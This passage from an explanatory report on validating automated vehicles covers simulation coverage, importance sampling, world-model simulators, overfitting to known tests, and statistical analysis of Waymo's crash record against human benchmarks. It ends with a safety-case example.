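*Coverage* measures how completely the tests represent the situations the car must handle. The percentage depends on how finely the developer divides those situations. Suppose a developer runs 100 cut-ins and sorts them by gap and speed. Three classes of each give nine cells, which 100 runs can easily fill, for a coverage of 100 percent. If the developer uses 30 classes of each instead, there are 900 cells, and the same runs cover at most 11 percent.

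Test coverage also depends on how the car behaves in the chosen scenarios. A developer might run 1,000 close cut-ins in which the car had already slowed for a red light, so it never had to brake for the other vehicle. The inputs would look varied, but the tests would include hardly any emergency braking. The UN's new Regulation No. 185 on automated driving therefore allows coverage to be measured on both the scenarios and the car's behaviour. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the relevant passages. Manufacturers must state their methods, metrics and targets, and assessors judge the combined coverage of virtual, track and road tests.

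Foretellix, which sells software for this work, goes too far in concluding that "miles driven is not evidence", since road tests contribute to the combined coverage. The regulation leaves manufacturers to justify their own targets, so an assessor has to check the size of the cells before comparing two coverage percentages.

The road network is a practical place to start for a service on a few listed streets, and the Dutch research organisation TNO recommends this in Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo's *Closing the safety validation gap* (2026). Our imaginary taxi operator could list every junction and permitted turn on its 22 km of streets, then check that each has at least one test.

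### Testing the dangerous cases more often

Covering a range of situations doesn't give a crash rate, because some of those situations happen daily and others once in a decade. Drawing situations at random, as often as they occur in traffic, does give a rate, but wastes nearly every run on uneventful driving. *Importance sampling* avoids most of this waste. Testers pick dangerous situations far more often than they really occur, then give each crash a smaller weight to correct for it:

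crash rate ≈ (1 ÷ n) × Σ c(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) ÷ q(xᵢ)

- **n** is the number of runs, and **xᵢ** is the situation in run i.
- **c(xᵢ)** is 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it doesn't.
- **p(xᵢ)** is the probability of that situation in real traffic.
- **q(xᵢ)** is the probability with which the testers pick it.

For example, suppose one cut-in in 1,000 is very close, and the car crashes in 1 percent of those and in no others. The true rate is then one crash per 100,000 cut-ins. The testers make half of their 10,000 runs very close, which produces about 50 crashes. Each has a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is:

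50 × 0.002 ÷ 10,000 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

Random sampling would have needed five million runs to produce 50 crashes.

The method depends on knowing which situations are dangerous. An ordinary cut-in has a weight of 0.999 ÷ 0.5, or almost 2. If the car crashed in one of them, that crash would add 2 ÷ 10,000 to the estimate and make it 21 times as high. If the testers never pick a situation in which the car can crash, the estimate leaves out those crashes. The result also depends on p. If very close cut-ins are twice as common on the road as in the traffic data, crashes are also twice as common as estimated.

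### Feng and colleagues' trained traffic

The best-known use of this idea is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), in which Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the simulated drivers around the car to find dangerous moments themselves. These drivers normally behave like those in recorded traffic. At selected moments, one of them makes a hostile move, such as a sudden cut-in, with a probability that a neural network has learned.

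Ordinary training failed because crashes were so rare that the network got almost no useful feedback. The researchers therefore removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. When they used the method only to search for crashes, it discarded 99.3 percent of the time steps.

In simulated 400 m runs on a two-lane motorway, the automated car crashed about once in six million runs with normal traffic and about once in 310 with the trained traffic. After weighting, the crash rates from the two methods matched within the precision of the experiment. Estimating the rate to within 30 percent took 190 million runs with normal traffic and an average of 91,000 with the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer.

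The researchers then drove a real Lincoln with open-source driving software on two test tracks in Michigan, surrounded by virtual cars. They needed about 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other to reach the same precision that would have required more than 20 million runs in normal traffic. The claim that the method makes testing up to 100,000 times faster comes from these results.

The claim is based on the number of test runs and excludes the computing needed to train the traffic, although the researchers reused one trained environment for a second model of automated car. The method varied only the other vehicles and the road layout, so the results don't cover rain or fog. On the track, lidar couldn't receive echoes from virtual cars, so the runs tested the automated car's decisions and movements but not its ability to detect traffic.

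They also found that a variant of the training method produced more and more crashes as training went on, yet underestimated the crash rate. A test that often makes a car crash may therefore be useful for finding faults but not for measuring risk.

### Learned world models as simulators

Feng and colleagues simulated traffic as positions and speeds, but a system that steers from camera images needs simulated images. Since 2025, developers have increasingly generated these with *world models*. A driving world model is a neural network that learns from recordings to generate what the car's sensors would record next, given what the car does. Wayve's *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an early example that lets users control the scene.

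*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a closed-loop test of driving software. The software chooses how to steer, accelerate or brake. A conventional simulator then calculates where the car and everything around it will be, and a world model generates the matching camera images. The software responds to those images, and the cycle repeats.

In February, Waymo (2026) announced a world model that produces lidar data as well as images. It builds on Genie 3, a general model that Google DeepMind trained on a wide range of videos, so Waymo's model can show things its cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, move other road users, or turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation.

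Testers can also take a recorded drive and make the car follow a different route. An older technique, which reconstructs the scene from recorded images, fails when the new route is too far from the original, as it is when testing a swerve, because no camera recorded the view from there. A world model generates the missing view, but what it generates may not match what was really there. If the car swerves around a parked van, the model may show an empty pavement behind the van in one run and a pedestrian in the next. Testers therefore have to repeat the run with different things behind the van before they conclude that the swerve was safe.

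The speed of image generation also limits simulation. *ZYT-World* (2026) generates images for seven cameras at four frames a second, using two graphics processors. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 7 m between frames. A pure software test can pause the simulated clock while each frame is generated, but a test with a real steering controller in the loop can't, because the controller runs in real time.

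Errors can also accumulate because each image is generated from the previous one. If the lane narrowed by just 0.5 percent every half second, a 3.5 m lane would be 2.6 m wide after 30 seconds, and a car that touched the line might not have made a steering error. *HorizonDrive* (2026) notes that the planner's own errors compound with those of the world model. Its example drives keep the road layout consistent over long runs, but a consistent layout can still have the wrong dimensions.

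### Comparing a simulator with the track

A small error in a simulator matters most when the car only just passes the test. If the initial gap in the earlier cut-in example is 10.5 m, a simulator that assumes braking of 6 m/s² predicts that the cars will miss each other by half a metre. If the real car brakes at only 5 m/s² on that surface, it needs 11.1 m and hits the other car at about 9 km/h. With an initial gap of 20 m, the car avoids a collision at either braking rate.

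Developers look for such errors by driving a concrete scenario on a track, usually with a soft dummy as the other car, and then replaying it in the simulator with the same speeds and timing. They compare when the car started to brake, how its speed and position changed, and how close it came to the dummy. They need to compare the sensor data separately, because if the real lidar gets 180 echoes from a wet black car and the simulated one gets 300, the car will detect obstacles too easily in simulation, even if the simulator models its brakes perfectly.

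Developers can then turn the measured error into a safety margin. Suppose that over ten replays the closest distance is on average 1.2 m larger in simulation than on the track, and the difference typically varies by 0.3 m. A cautious developer might pass a simulated run only if the car kept at least 1.2 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.8 m away, and repeat the doubtful cases on the track. The EU rules require manufacturers to estimate the uncertainty in their results and add a suitable safety margin.

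That margin applies only in conditions where the developer has checked it. Replays on dry asphalt at up to 60 km/h don't justify simulated tests on wet cobbles. The EU rules require manufacturers to define the scope of the simulator and keep every version that has produced evidence for approval. The UN's new rules also require credible test tools, and an amendment proposed in June 2026 would require manufacturers to document the limits of each tool, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

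World models need the same comparison, and published evidence has only begun to appear. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) compared six versions of a driving system in simulation and in real vehicles. For dangerous lane changes and late braking, the simulated ranking of the versions matched the real one, with correlations of −0.88 and −0.84. (The negative sign probably means that one measure counted errors while the other scored good driving.) This is encouraging, but with only six versions, the true correlation behind the first figure could be as weak as −0.2. A correct ranking also doesn't give the crash rate of the best version. *X-World 1.6* (2026) reports only that road testers noticed better driving after the system was trained in its world model, and gives no figures.

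The other drivers in a simulation have to be realistic too. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) compares 1,715 simulated vehicles with recorded ones on their distributions of acceleration, relative speed and time left before a collision. Matching these distributions rules out traffic that is generally too timid or too aggressive, but it can't show whether a particular driver would give way when the automated car starts to merge, and the merge may fail if that driver doesn't.

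### Where simulation and the real car came apart

*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) examines what happens when engineers move published driving models onto real vehicles. In one check, the same planner received real camera frames and simulated versions of them. The two planned paths were a median of 15 cm apart after four seconds, and the go-or-stop decisions matched on 99 percent of frames.

Disagreement on 1 percent of decisions can affect many closed-loop runs, because each run contains many decisions. If the planner decides twice a second for 20 seconds and the disagreements are independent, about a third of the runs contain at least one. In practice disagreements probably cluster in difficult scenes, which would affect fewer runs, but these are the runs that a safety test is meant to examine.

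Timing caused a larger discrepancy. One model works best when it stores an image in memory every half second. When it stored every frame from a faster camera, its score for detecting vehicles fell from 0.481 to 0.420, although the scenes and the network were unchanged. Relabelling the frames as half a second apart didn't help, but storing one every half second restored the score. A simulator that ran in half-second steps would not have revealed the problem.

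Simple scores can also mislead. Many benchmarks use *open-loop* tests, which compare the planned path with a recorded drive but never let the car follow its plan. *WorldOcc* (2026) reports that such scores correlate poorly with closed-loop results. *Beyond the Benchmark* compared a model with two versions retrained with rewards for their planned paths, and found that a score for planned paths didn't reflect which of them drove more successfully in closed-loop simulation.

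### Tests that the developer already knows

The retrained models point to a wider problem. When developers keep adjusting software until it passes a fixed set of tests, the results improve faster than the driving does. Engineers call this *overfitting*, and it can happen without dishonesty. Suppose 20 versions of the software each fail in 5 percent of situations, though not in the same ones. In a set of 200 tests, the average version fails ten times, but the luckiest fails only four or five times. A developer who picks that version would report a failure rate of about 2 percent, but it would fail about 5 percent of a fresh set of tests.

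Track tests have a similar problem because the dummies look alike. A network can become very good at detecting a standard foam car and still miss a muddy van with ladders on its roof.

The usual remedy is to withhold some scenarios from the manufacturer. Under the EU rules, the authority chooses combinations of speeds, positions and road curvature after the manufacturer has declared the system's limits. Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues (2025) explain in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* that the manufacturer still carries out most of the tests, while the authority decides which to witness or conduct itself. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a proposed explanation of the new UN rules would let assessors choose scenarios within the operating conditions, at their edge or outside them.

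Tests that catch opposite errors also help. A car could pass every obstacle test by braking hard for anything on the road, so the EU rules also include a test with a harmless object, such as a manhole cover or a small branch. The car fails if it responds with emergency braking of more than 5 m/s². A pair of tests like this would have revealed the drawback of Uber's one-second braking pause before the Tempe crash.

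A hidden scenario stops being hidden once a car fails it, because the developer has to learn what happened to correct the failure. The independent tester can easily replace it by drawing new values from the same logical scenario, but this only protects against tuning to particular values. A car that can handle every cut-in may still fail when a lorry sheds its load, so the tester also needs to add new kinds of situation.

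Keeping a scenario secret does not help if the simulator is wrong. If an assessor runs secret cut-in scenarios on a manufacturer's simulator that overestimates the car's braking, the car will pass tests it should fail, just as it would with known scenarios. The EU rules therefore forbid approval based on simulation alone and require the authority to conduct or witness physical tests.

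## Measuring safety from miles driven on public roads

Testing on public roads requires no simulator and exposes the vehicles to real drivers. But serious crashes are rare, so a fleet has to drive a very long way before its record shows much about them.

### How far a fleet must drive without a death

In 2013 about 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. Suppose an automated car is exactly that dangerous, and that deaths occur independently of each other at a steady rate of r per mile. The chance that a fleet of these cars drives n miles without a death is e^(−rn). This chance shrinks as the distance grows, and the developer needs the distance at which it falls to 5 percent:

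e^(−rn) = 0.05

n = −ln(0.05) ÷ r ≈ 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet that drives 275 million miles (about 440 million km) without a death supports the claim, at 95 percent confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation published this figure in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Driving that far looked impractical at the time, because 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have needed more than 12 years. Waymo now drives over 4 million miles a week, so it covers that distance in about 16 months.

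The human rate has also varied. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At 1.4, the fleet would need to drive only 214 million miles.

A good car can easily fail this test. If its true death rate is half the human rate, it can expect 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, and its chance of having none is only 22 percent. One death doesn't show that the car is dangerous, but it raises the distance needed to support the same claim:

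| Deaths so far | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

A developer should choose the row of the table in advance. A developer that keeps driving after each death until it reaches the next row's distance gets several chances to pass, so a car no safer than a human driver would pass more than 5 percent of the time.

The calculation treats the whole fleet as one unchanging driver, so software updates weaken it. If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets a major update every three months, each version covers about 52 million miles, less than a fifth of the miles required. Restarting the count from zero after each update would be too strict, since most of the software stays the same, but counting every old mile in full assumes that the update made nothing worse.

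### Using evidence from before the drive

Bayesian methods offer a way between these extremes. An assessor first states how likely each possible death rate seems, given the simulations, track tests and experience with earlier software. This is the *prior*. The assessor then updates it with the miles driven. In one simple version, the prior counts as m miles already driven without a death. After n more miles without one, the probability that the true rate is above r is:

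e^(−(m + n)r)

Suppose the assessor decides that the earlier evidence is worth 200 million miles. With r at the human rate, the probability that the car is worse than a human starts at 11 percent and falls to 4 percent after 100 million miles without a death. If there is one death in those 100 million miles, the probability instead rises to 16 percent.

The fleet has reached the usual 5 percent threshold in far fewer than 275 million miles, but only because the assessor credited it with 200 million. If the earlier evidence counts as 50 million miles instead, the probability after the same drive is still 20 percent. No formula converts simulated miles into real ones, so a developer has to justify its choice of m.

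Researchers at City, University of London, developed *conservative Bayesian inference* to reduce this dependence on judgement. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as being 90 percent sure that the rate is below some value, and the method uses the most pessimistic prior that fits this belief. Popov (2026), in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, found that the method doesn't always work as intended. In an example without accidents, its prediction was slightly more optimistic than a more detailed model's. After two accidents, its prediction became so pessimistic that Popov considered it of little practical use.

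The more detailed model gives each operating condition its own crash rate and weights the rates by how often the car meets each condition. Suppose a fleet drives 95 percent of its miles in dry weather, with an estimated one crash per million miles, and 5 percent in heavy rain, with an estimated ten. Its overall estimate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 crashes per million miles. After a month without crashes, both estimates fall by a tenth, but the fleet now drives 20 percent of its miles in heavy rain. The overall estimate therefore rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.52. Popov points out that a single-rate model misses this effect. The same problem arises when a robotaxi company expands onto freeways or into a snowy city, because its past miles provide little evidence about either.

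### Waymo's record

Companies can learn more quickly from injuries than from deaths, because injuries are far more common. Kusano, Scanlon and other Waymo researchers took this approach in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver) up to January 2025. They took Waymo's crash data from its mandatory reports to NHTSA. For the human benchmark, they combined police-reported crashes with state estimates of distance driven, matching Waymo's vehicle types, road types and locations.

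Waymo's crash rate was significantly lower than that of human drivers for all three outcomes compared: crashes in which anyone reported an injury, crashes in which an airbag deployed, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or death. The largest reduction came from collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96 percent less frequent (95 percent confidence interval, 87 to 99 percent) and airbag crashes were 91 percent less frequent (76 to 98 percent). Waymo's rate was not significantly higher than that of human drivers for any of the 11 crash types.

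Waymo updates this comparison on its website, where the newest figures in late November 2026 ran to the end of June. By then its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Compared with average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes, 82 percent fewer airbag crashes and 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. Injury crashes break down as follows, leaving out a few small groups:

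| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

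For steering, the most relevant crash types are single-vehicle crashes, which include cars leaving the road, and side-by-side collisions, which often begin with one car drifting or changing lanes. Both are much rarer with Waymo's cars than with human drivers. The evidence on head-on collisions is weaker. Waymo's cars were in nine that set off an airbag, compared with 13 expected, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The nine may include crashes in which the other driver crossed the centre line.

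### How certain "95 percent fewer" is

Waymo reports 94.82 percent fewer serious crashes, a reduction of 55. The expected number was therefore about 58 (55 ÷ 0.9482), and the observed number was 3.

Three is a small count, so chance could have affected it considerably. Under a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare independent events, the usual 95 percent interval for the true average over this distance is 0.62 to 8.8. An average of 0.62 would give a 2.5 percent chance of seeing three or more, and an average of 8.8 would give a 2.5 percent chance of seeing three or fewer. Dividing both ends by 58 gives 1 to 15 percent of the human rate, or a reduction of 85 to 99 percent.

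This interval doesn't account for uncertainty in the benchmark of 58. But even with the smallest reduction in the interval, Waymo would match the human rate only if the benchmark were more than six times too high. Errors in counting Waymo's crashes matter more. A crash enters this category only if the police report records a serious injury or death, and Waymo marks the case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If three unknown cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall to 90 percent, with an interval of 77 to 96 percent.

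Results for single cities need more careful interpretation. Based on Waymo's rates, San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 58 expected crashes and two of the three actual crashes, and Phoenix accounts for the third. Atlanta shows a 100 percent reduction, but human drivers would be expected to have only about two serious crashes over the same distance, and they would have none about 15 percent of the time. The Atlanta figure by itself is therefore weak evidence.

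In earlier updates, Waymo reported 92 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers over 170 million miles and 94 percent fewer over 220 million miles. If the benchmark rate has stayed about the same, all three updates are consistent with a total of exactly three serious crashes. That would mean no new serious crashes in the latest 100 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about 21. However, police reports for some recent crashes may still be pending.

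Two crashes since June will probably raise the count. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* reports that on 26 July a car in Los Angeles seriously injured a pedestrian, then crossed the centre line and hit a Waymo. Waymo counts the worst injury in the whole sequence, so the pedestrian's injury could be included. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* reports that on 16 November an oncoming car in Phoenix hit a stopped Waymo and pushed it into another, and that one person had life-threatening injuries. Because Waymo counts each of its crashed vehicles, the Phoenix crash could add two to the total, and the two crashes together could raise it from three to six. Even then, allowing for the miles driven since June, the reduction would be about 92 percent.

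### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo's total is now close to RAND's 275 million miles, but RAND's figure requires that there be no deaths, and people have died in crashes that involved Waymo's cars. Humanoid Liability describes a crash in San Francisco in January 2025 as the first fatal one involving a driverless car with nobody in it. In another fatal crash, in Tempe on 14 September 2025, an empty Waymo was turning right and had yielded to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist ran into it from behind, according to Boing Boing (2025). Less than a second later, another vehicle struck and killed the motorcyclist, and its driver fled. The federal crash report, which Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces, lists the outcome as a fatality.

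Under Waymo's rules, both crashes belong in the serious injury or death category, so they are probably two of the three. At the national rate, 271 million miles of human driving would lead to three or four deaths. Two deaths are compatible with a true average of anywhere from 0.2 to 7.2 over that distance, so the true rate could be a small fraction of the human rate or about twice as high.

Even this comparison is rough. The national rate covers rural roads and freeways, while Waymo's figures cover only city streets. The national rate also counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved, and divides by the distance all vehicles drove. A single fleet's count includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars, so the expected number is more than three or four if its cars drive like average humans.

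Waymo says it has driven too few miles to report deaths separately. It argues that its cars avoid the main causes of fatal crashes, such as speeding and drunk driving, and cites its simulations of past crashes in Chandler. The large reduction in serious injuries also makes a reduction in deaths likely, since similar crashes cause both. But a rare failure that almost always kills, such as steering into oncoming traffic at high speed, would barely change the injury figures.

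### Roads, times and crashes that nobody reports

A lower crash rate than human drivers have means little if the humans drove on more dangerous roads. Waymo takes its human crashes from the counties where it operates, excludes freeways for both its cars and human drivers, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for time of day because the data on human mileage are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the benchmark is unfairly low for Waymo if its cars drive more at night than human drivers do, and too high if they drive less. None of the counties gets much snow, so the results don't apply to snowy roads.

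Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to account for crashes never reported to police. Using a disputed NHTSA estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, it puts the human rate at 3.77 per million miles, compared with 0.67 for its own vehicles, a reduction of 82 percent. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and the reduction would still be 74 percent. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

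Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because the police data used for comparison don't count untouched vehicles either. This makes the comparison consistent, but it can leave out a kind of harm that robotaxis may cause more often than human drivers do. For example, if a cyclist swerves around a robotaxi stopped in an odd place and hits another car, the comparison doesn't count the robotaxi's part in the crash.

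Crash rates don't capture harm that occurs without a collision. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) gives the example of a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Crash rates also leave out cases where a car illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, the behaviour that led to one of Waymo's recalls.

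### Empty cars, newer cars and fault

A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who can get hurt, while a robotaxi is often empty. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that 52 percent of driverless crashes in the US involved an empty car. Someone was injured in 28 percent of the driverless crashes in Jang's comparison and in 66 percent of the human-driven ones. When the driverless car had passengers, someone was injured in 44 percent of crashes, so empty cars explain about 42 percent of the gap.

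This figure describes how severe crashes are once they happen, but it can also be used to check the injury rate. If all of Waymo's crashes injured someone as often as its crashes with passengers aboard do, its injury rate would rise from 0.67 to about 1.04 per million miles, and the reduction would shrink from 82 to 72 percent. The check is crude because trips with passengers may use different streets at different times than trips without them.

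Waymo accepts that empty cars account for part of the reduction in injuries. But it points out that its figures include injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes that set off airbags fell by about as much as crashes that caused injuries, which is a good reason to think that empty cars explain only a small part of the reduction.

Empty driving also adds risk, since a taxi that drives an empty mile for each mile with a passenger can crash on either one. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. If half the miles are empty, the rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles doubles to 1.34 per million miles with a passenger, which is still about 64 percent below the human rate per vehicle mile. Human taxi drivers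 also cover empty miles, so a comparison with them would favour Waymo more.

Waymo's cars are also newer than the average car. Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, tested whether this matters in a study of liability claims over 25.3 million miles. According to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared only with drivers of recent models, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. New safety equipment therefore explains little of the difference.

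Liability claims also give some indication of fault, but a claim is only a demand for compensation, so the number of claims doesn't equal the number of crashes that Waymo's cars caused. Waymo says that fault is a legal question, and its crash rates include every crash, whoever caused it. The comparison with human drivers is fair as long as the human benchmark does the same. Counting every crash also prevents a company from excusing a car that brakes without reason and is hit from behind.

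### What independent researchers found

Waymo chose the methods for its comparison, and its employees wrote most of the papers supporting it. Outsiders can check much of the work because Waymo publishes its mileage and identifies each crash by its federal report number. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made a separate comparison covering 2021 to 2024.

IIHS researchers read the reports on automated-car crashes and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, rather than estimating how many human crashes went unreported. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), 22 percent of the 736 crashes qualified, and 64 of these involved a driverless Waymo. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo's rate over about 50 million miles was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. This is a 68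 percent reduction, and a Poisson interval for the 64 crashes puts it between about 60 and 76 percent.

IIHS found a larger reduction, 81 percent, for injury crashes, which is close to Waymo's figure. IIHS's results vary more between cities than Waymo's do. The overall crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes. IIHS included minor crashes, for which Waymo's advantage seems to be smaller, but this may not explain the whole difference. In Austin, the overall crash rate was 4 percent higher than for human drivers, based on a small sample.

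*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the paper behind the IIHS results, also reports that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40 percent less often. The second figure is reassuring because one would expect more collisions from behind if the cars often braked for no reason.

IIHS still depended on mileage from Waymo and on crash descriptions written by the companies. Jang tested how misleading such descriptions can be by comparing them with recorded points of contact. The contact points showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other one in 26 crashes, but a language model that read only the descriptions classified it as the striking vehicle in seven of those. Even according to the contact points, automated cars in the more severe rear-end crashes struck another vehicle only about one-eighth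 as often as they were struck, whereas human-driven cars strike and are struck equally often.

None of these studies can separate the results of old software from those of new software. Waymo combines all versions because smaller samples would be less conclusive, and notes that recent miles make up a growing share of the total. This is a reasonable way to measure the service as a whole, but it is slow to reveal a bad update. Waymo drove about 51 million miles from April to June 2026. Even if new software had tripled the rate of serious crashes, Waymo would have had fewer than two on average over that distance, with an almost one in five chance of having none.

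### What other operators publish

Waymo is the only American operator whose figures allow this comparison. According to IIHS, companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles. From 2021 to 2024, IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, including those with a supervisor in the car. Without Zoox's mileage, nobody outside the company can tell how its crash rate compares with that of human drivers or Waymo. Ten crashes would match the human rate over 2.5 million miles and roughly match Waymo's over 8 million.

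One company's good record doesn't show that another company's cars are safe. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024), an early comparison in San Francisco, found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's, though each company had driven only about a million miles or less. It also found that supervised automated cars crashed about as often as Uber drivers did. A supervised car's record measures the person and the software together, so it can't show how the software would perform alone.

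Tesla's safety reports give the average distance between crashes for cars using its driver assistance. This figure doesn't measure the safety of the system alone, because drivers may have prevented many crashes by taking over. Drivers also choose when to switch the system on, and may do so mostly on easy roads. A fair comparison with unassisted driving would need data from similar cars on the same roads, using the same definition of a crash.

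Distance between crashes is also an awkward measure, because equal increases in distance don't mean equal reductions in the crash rate. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles between crashes halves the rate, but adding another 250,000 miles to a distance of 750,000 cuts it by only a quarter. Another common mistake is to compare a fleet's crashed vehicles per mile with the number of crashes per mile nationwide. In 2022 the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company that compared its cars with the lower figure would make them look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

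Chinese operators such as Baidu announce distances and numbers of rides, but their crashes in China fall outside the American reporting rules. Distances and lists of crashes are each hard to interpret without the other. Some of the distances are also short. The Arcfox AlphaS Level 3 pilot fleet had covered about 93,000 miles by mid-October 2026. At the human crash rate in the IIHS study, a fleet would have about a two in three chance of driving that far without a police-reportable crash.

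### Why disengagement counts mislead

Before driverless cars had driven enough miles for people to compare their crash rates, journalists and investors often ranked companies by *disengagements*, times when a test car's automation switched off or its supervisor took over. California required companies to report these counts, and fewer disengagements per mile seemed to mean a better system.

The number of disengagements depends heavily on where a company tests and how cautious its supervisors are. Suppose one company tests on quiet motorways and has two disengagements per 100,000 miles, half of which prevent a crash. Another tests in a busy city centre and has 20 over the same distance, and one in 50 prevents a crash. Without supervisors, the motorway cars would have crashed once per 100,000 miles and the city cars 0.4 times. The city company has the safer system, even though it has ten times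 as many disengagements and drives on harder roads.

Ranking companies by how often supervisors take over also rewards dangerous behaviour. Until a car fails to cope, a company looks better if its supervisors wait to see what the car does than if they take over early whenever something looks odd. A company can also improve its count by avoiding difficult streets, where it has the most to learn.

Disengagements are still useful inside a company. Engineers can replay each one in simulation to estimate whether the car would have hit anything, and how hard, if the supervisor hadn't intervened. A count of disengagements is meaningless for a car with nobody in the driver's seat. The nearest equivalent is how often the car asks remote staff for help, which companies refused to tell Senator Markey's office.

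## Building the safety case and deciding to release

A company has to decide whether to release a software version that has driven very few miles, but crash statistics describe software that has driven millions. The company also has results from hazard analyses, simulations, track tests and fault tests, but each measures something different. The safety case explains how these results together support the conclusion that the new version is safe enough.

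### One branch in full

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) defines the basic terms. A *claim* is an assertion about the system, *evidence* is the factual material that supports it, and an *argument* is the reasoning that connects them. An *assumption* is a claim accepted without support. "The taxi is adequately safe" is too vague for a test to confirm or refute, so engineers divide it into narrower claims until they can check each one against evidence.

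Before the engineers can argue that our imaginary taxi stays in its lane in heavy rain, they have to make the claim precise. The taxi is allowed to drive in up to 10 mm of rain an hour, and above 4 mm it stays below 30 km/h, so "heavy" can mean 4 to 10 mm an hour. If the taxi is 1.9 m wide and aims for the middle of a 3.25 m lane, it has 67.5 cm to spare on each side.

Engineers often draw such an argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which calls claims *goals* and puts them in rectangles. Parallelograms hold strategies for dividing goals into subgoals, circles hold evidence, and ovals hold assumptions. The table lists what these shapes would contain here, with invented results.

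| Box | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal 1 | In rain of 4 to 10 mm an hour, the taxi stays in its lane on all 22 km of its streets |
| Strategy | Show that the taxi knows where the lane is, follows its path, and stops before the rain gets too heavy |
| Goal 2 | On at least 999 of 1,000 trips along a street, the estimated lane centre stays within 30 cm of the true one |
| Evidence | 3,000 supervised trips in rain, compared with a survey of the lanes; no error above 30 cm |
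| Goal 3 | The taxi stays within 20 cm of its planned path on wet asphalt and cobbles |
| Evidence | 200 track runs under sprinklers; largest deviation 14 cm |
| Goal 4 | The taxi stops before the rain exceeds 10 mm an hour |
| Evidence | 40 real showers, measured with a roadside rain gauge; the taxi stopped in time in all 40 |
| Assumption | The drains work, so no water deeper than 5 cm collects on the street |

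Errors of 30 and 20 cm total 50 cm at worst, which leaves 17.5 cm before the taxi touches the line. The 3,000 trips support goal 2 at 95 percent confidence, by the same rule that gave 275 million miles for deaths (3.0 ÷ 3,000 is one in 1,000). The assumption needs checking every autumn, when leaves can block a drain.

The strategy may also be incomplete, because rain fouls sensors as well as wetting the road. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes lorries that detect a degraded sensor, clean it with compressed air and washer fluid, and pull over if cleaning isn't enough. If the taxi relies on a similar system, this branch needs a fifth goal to cover it.

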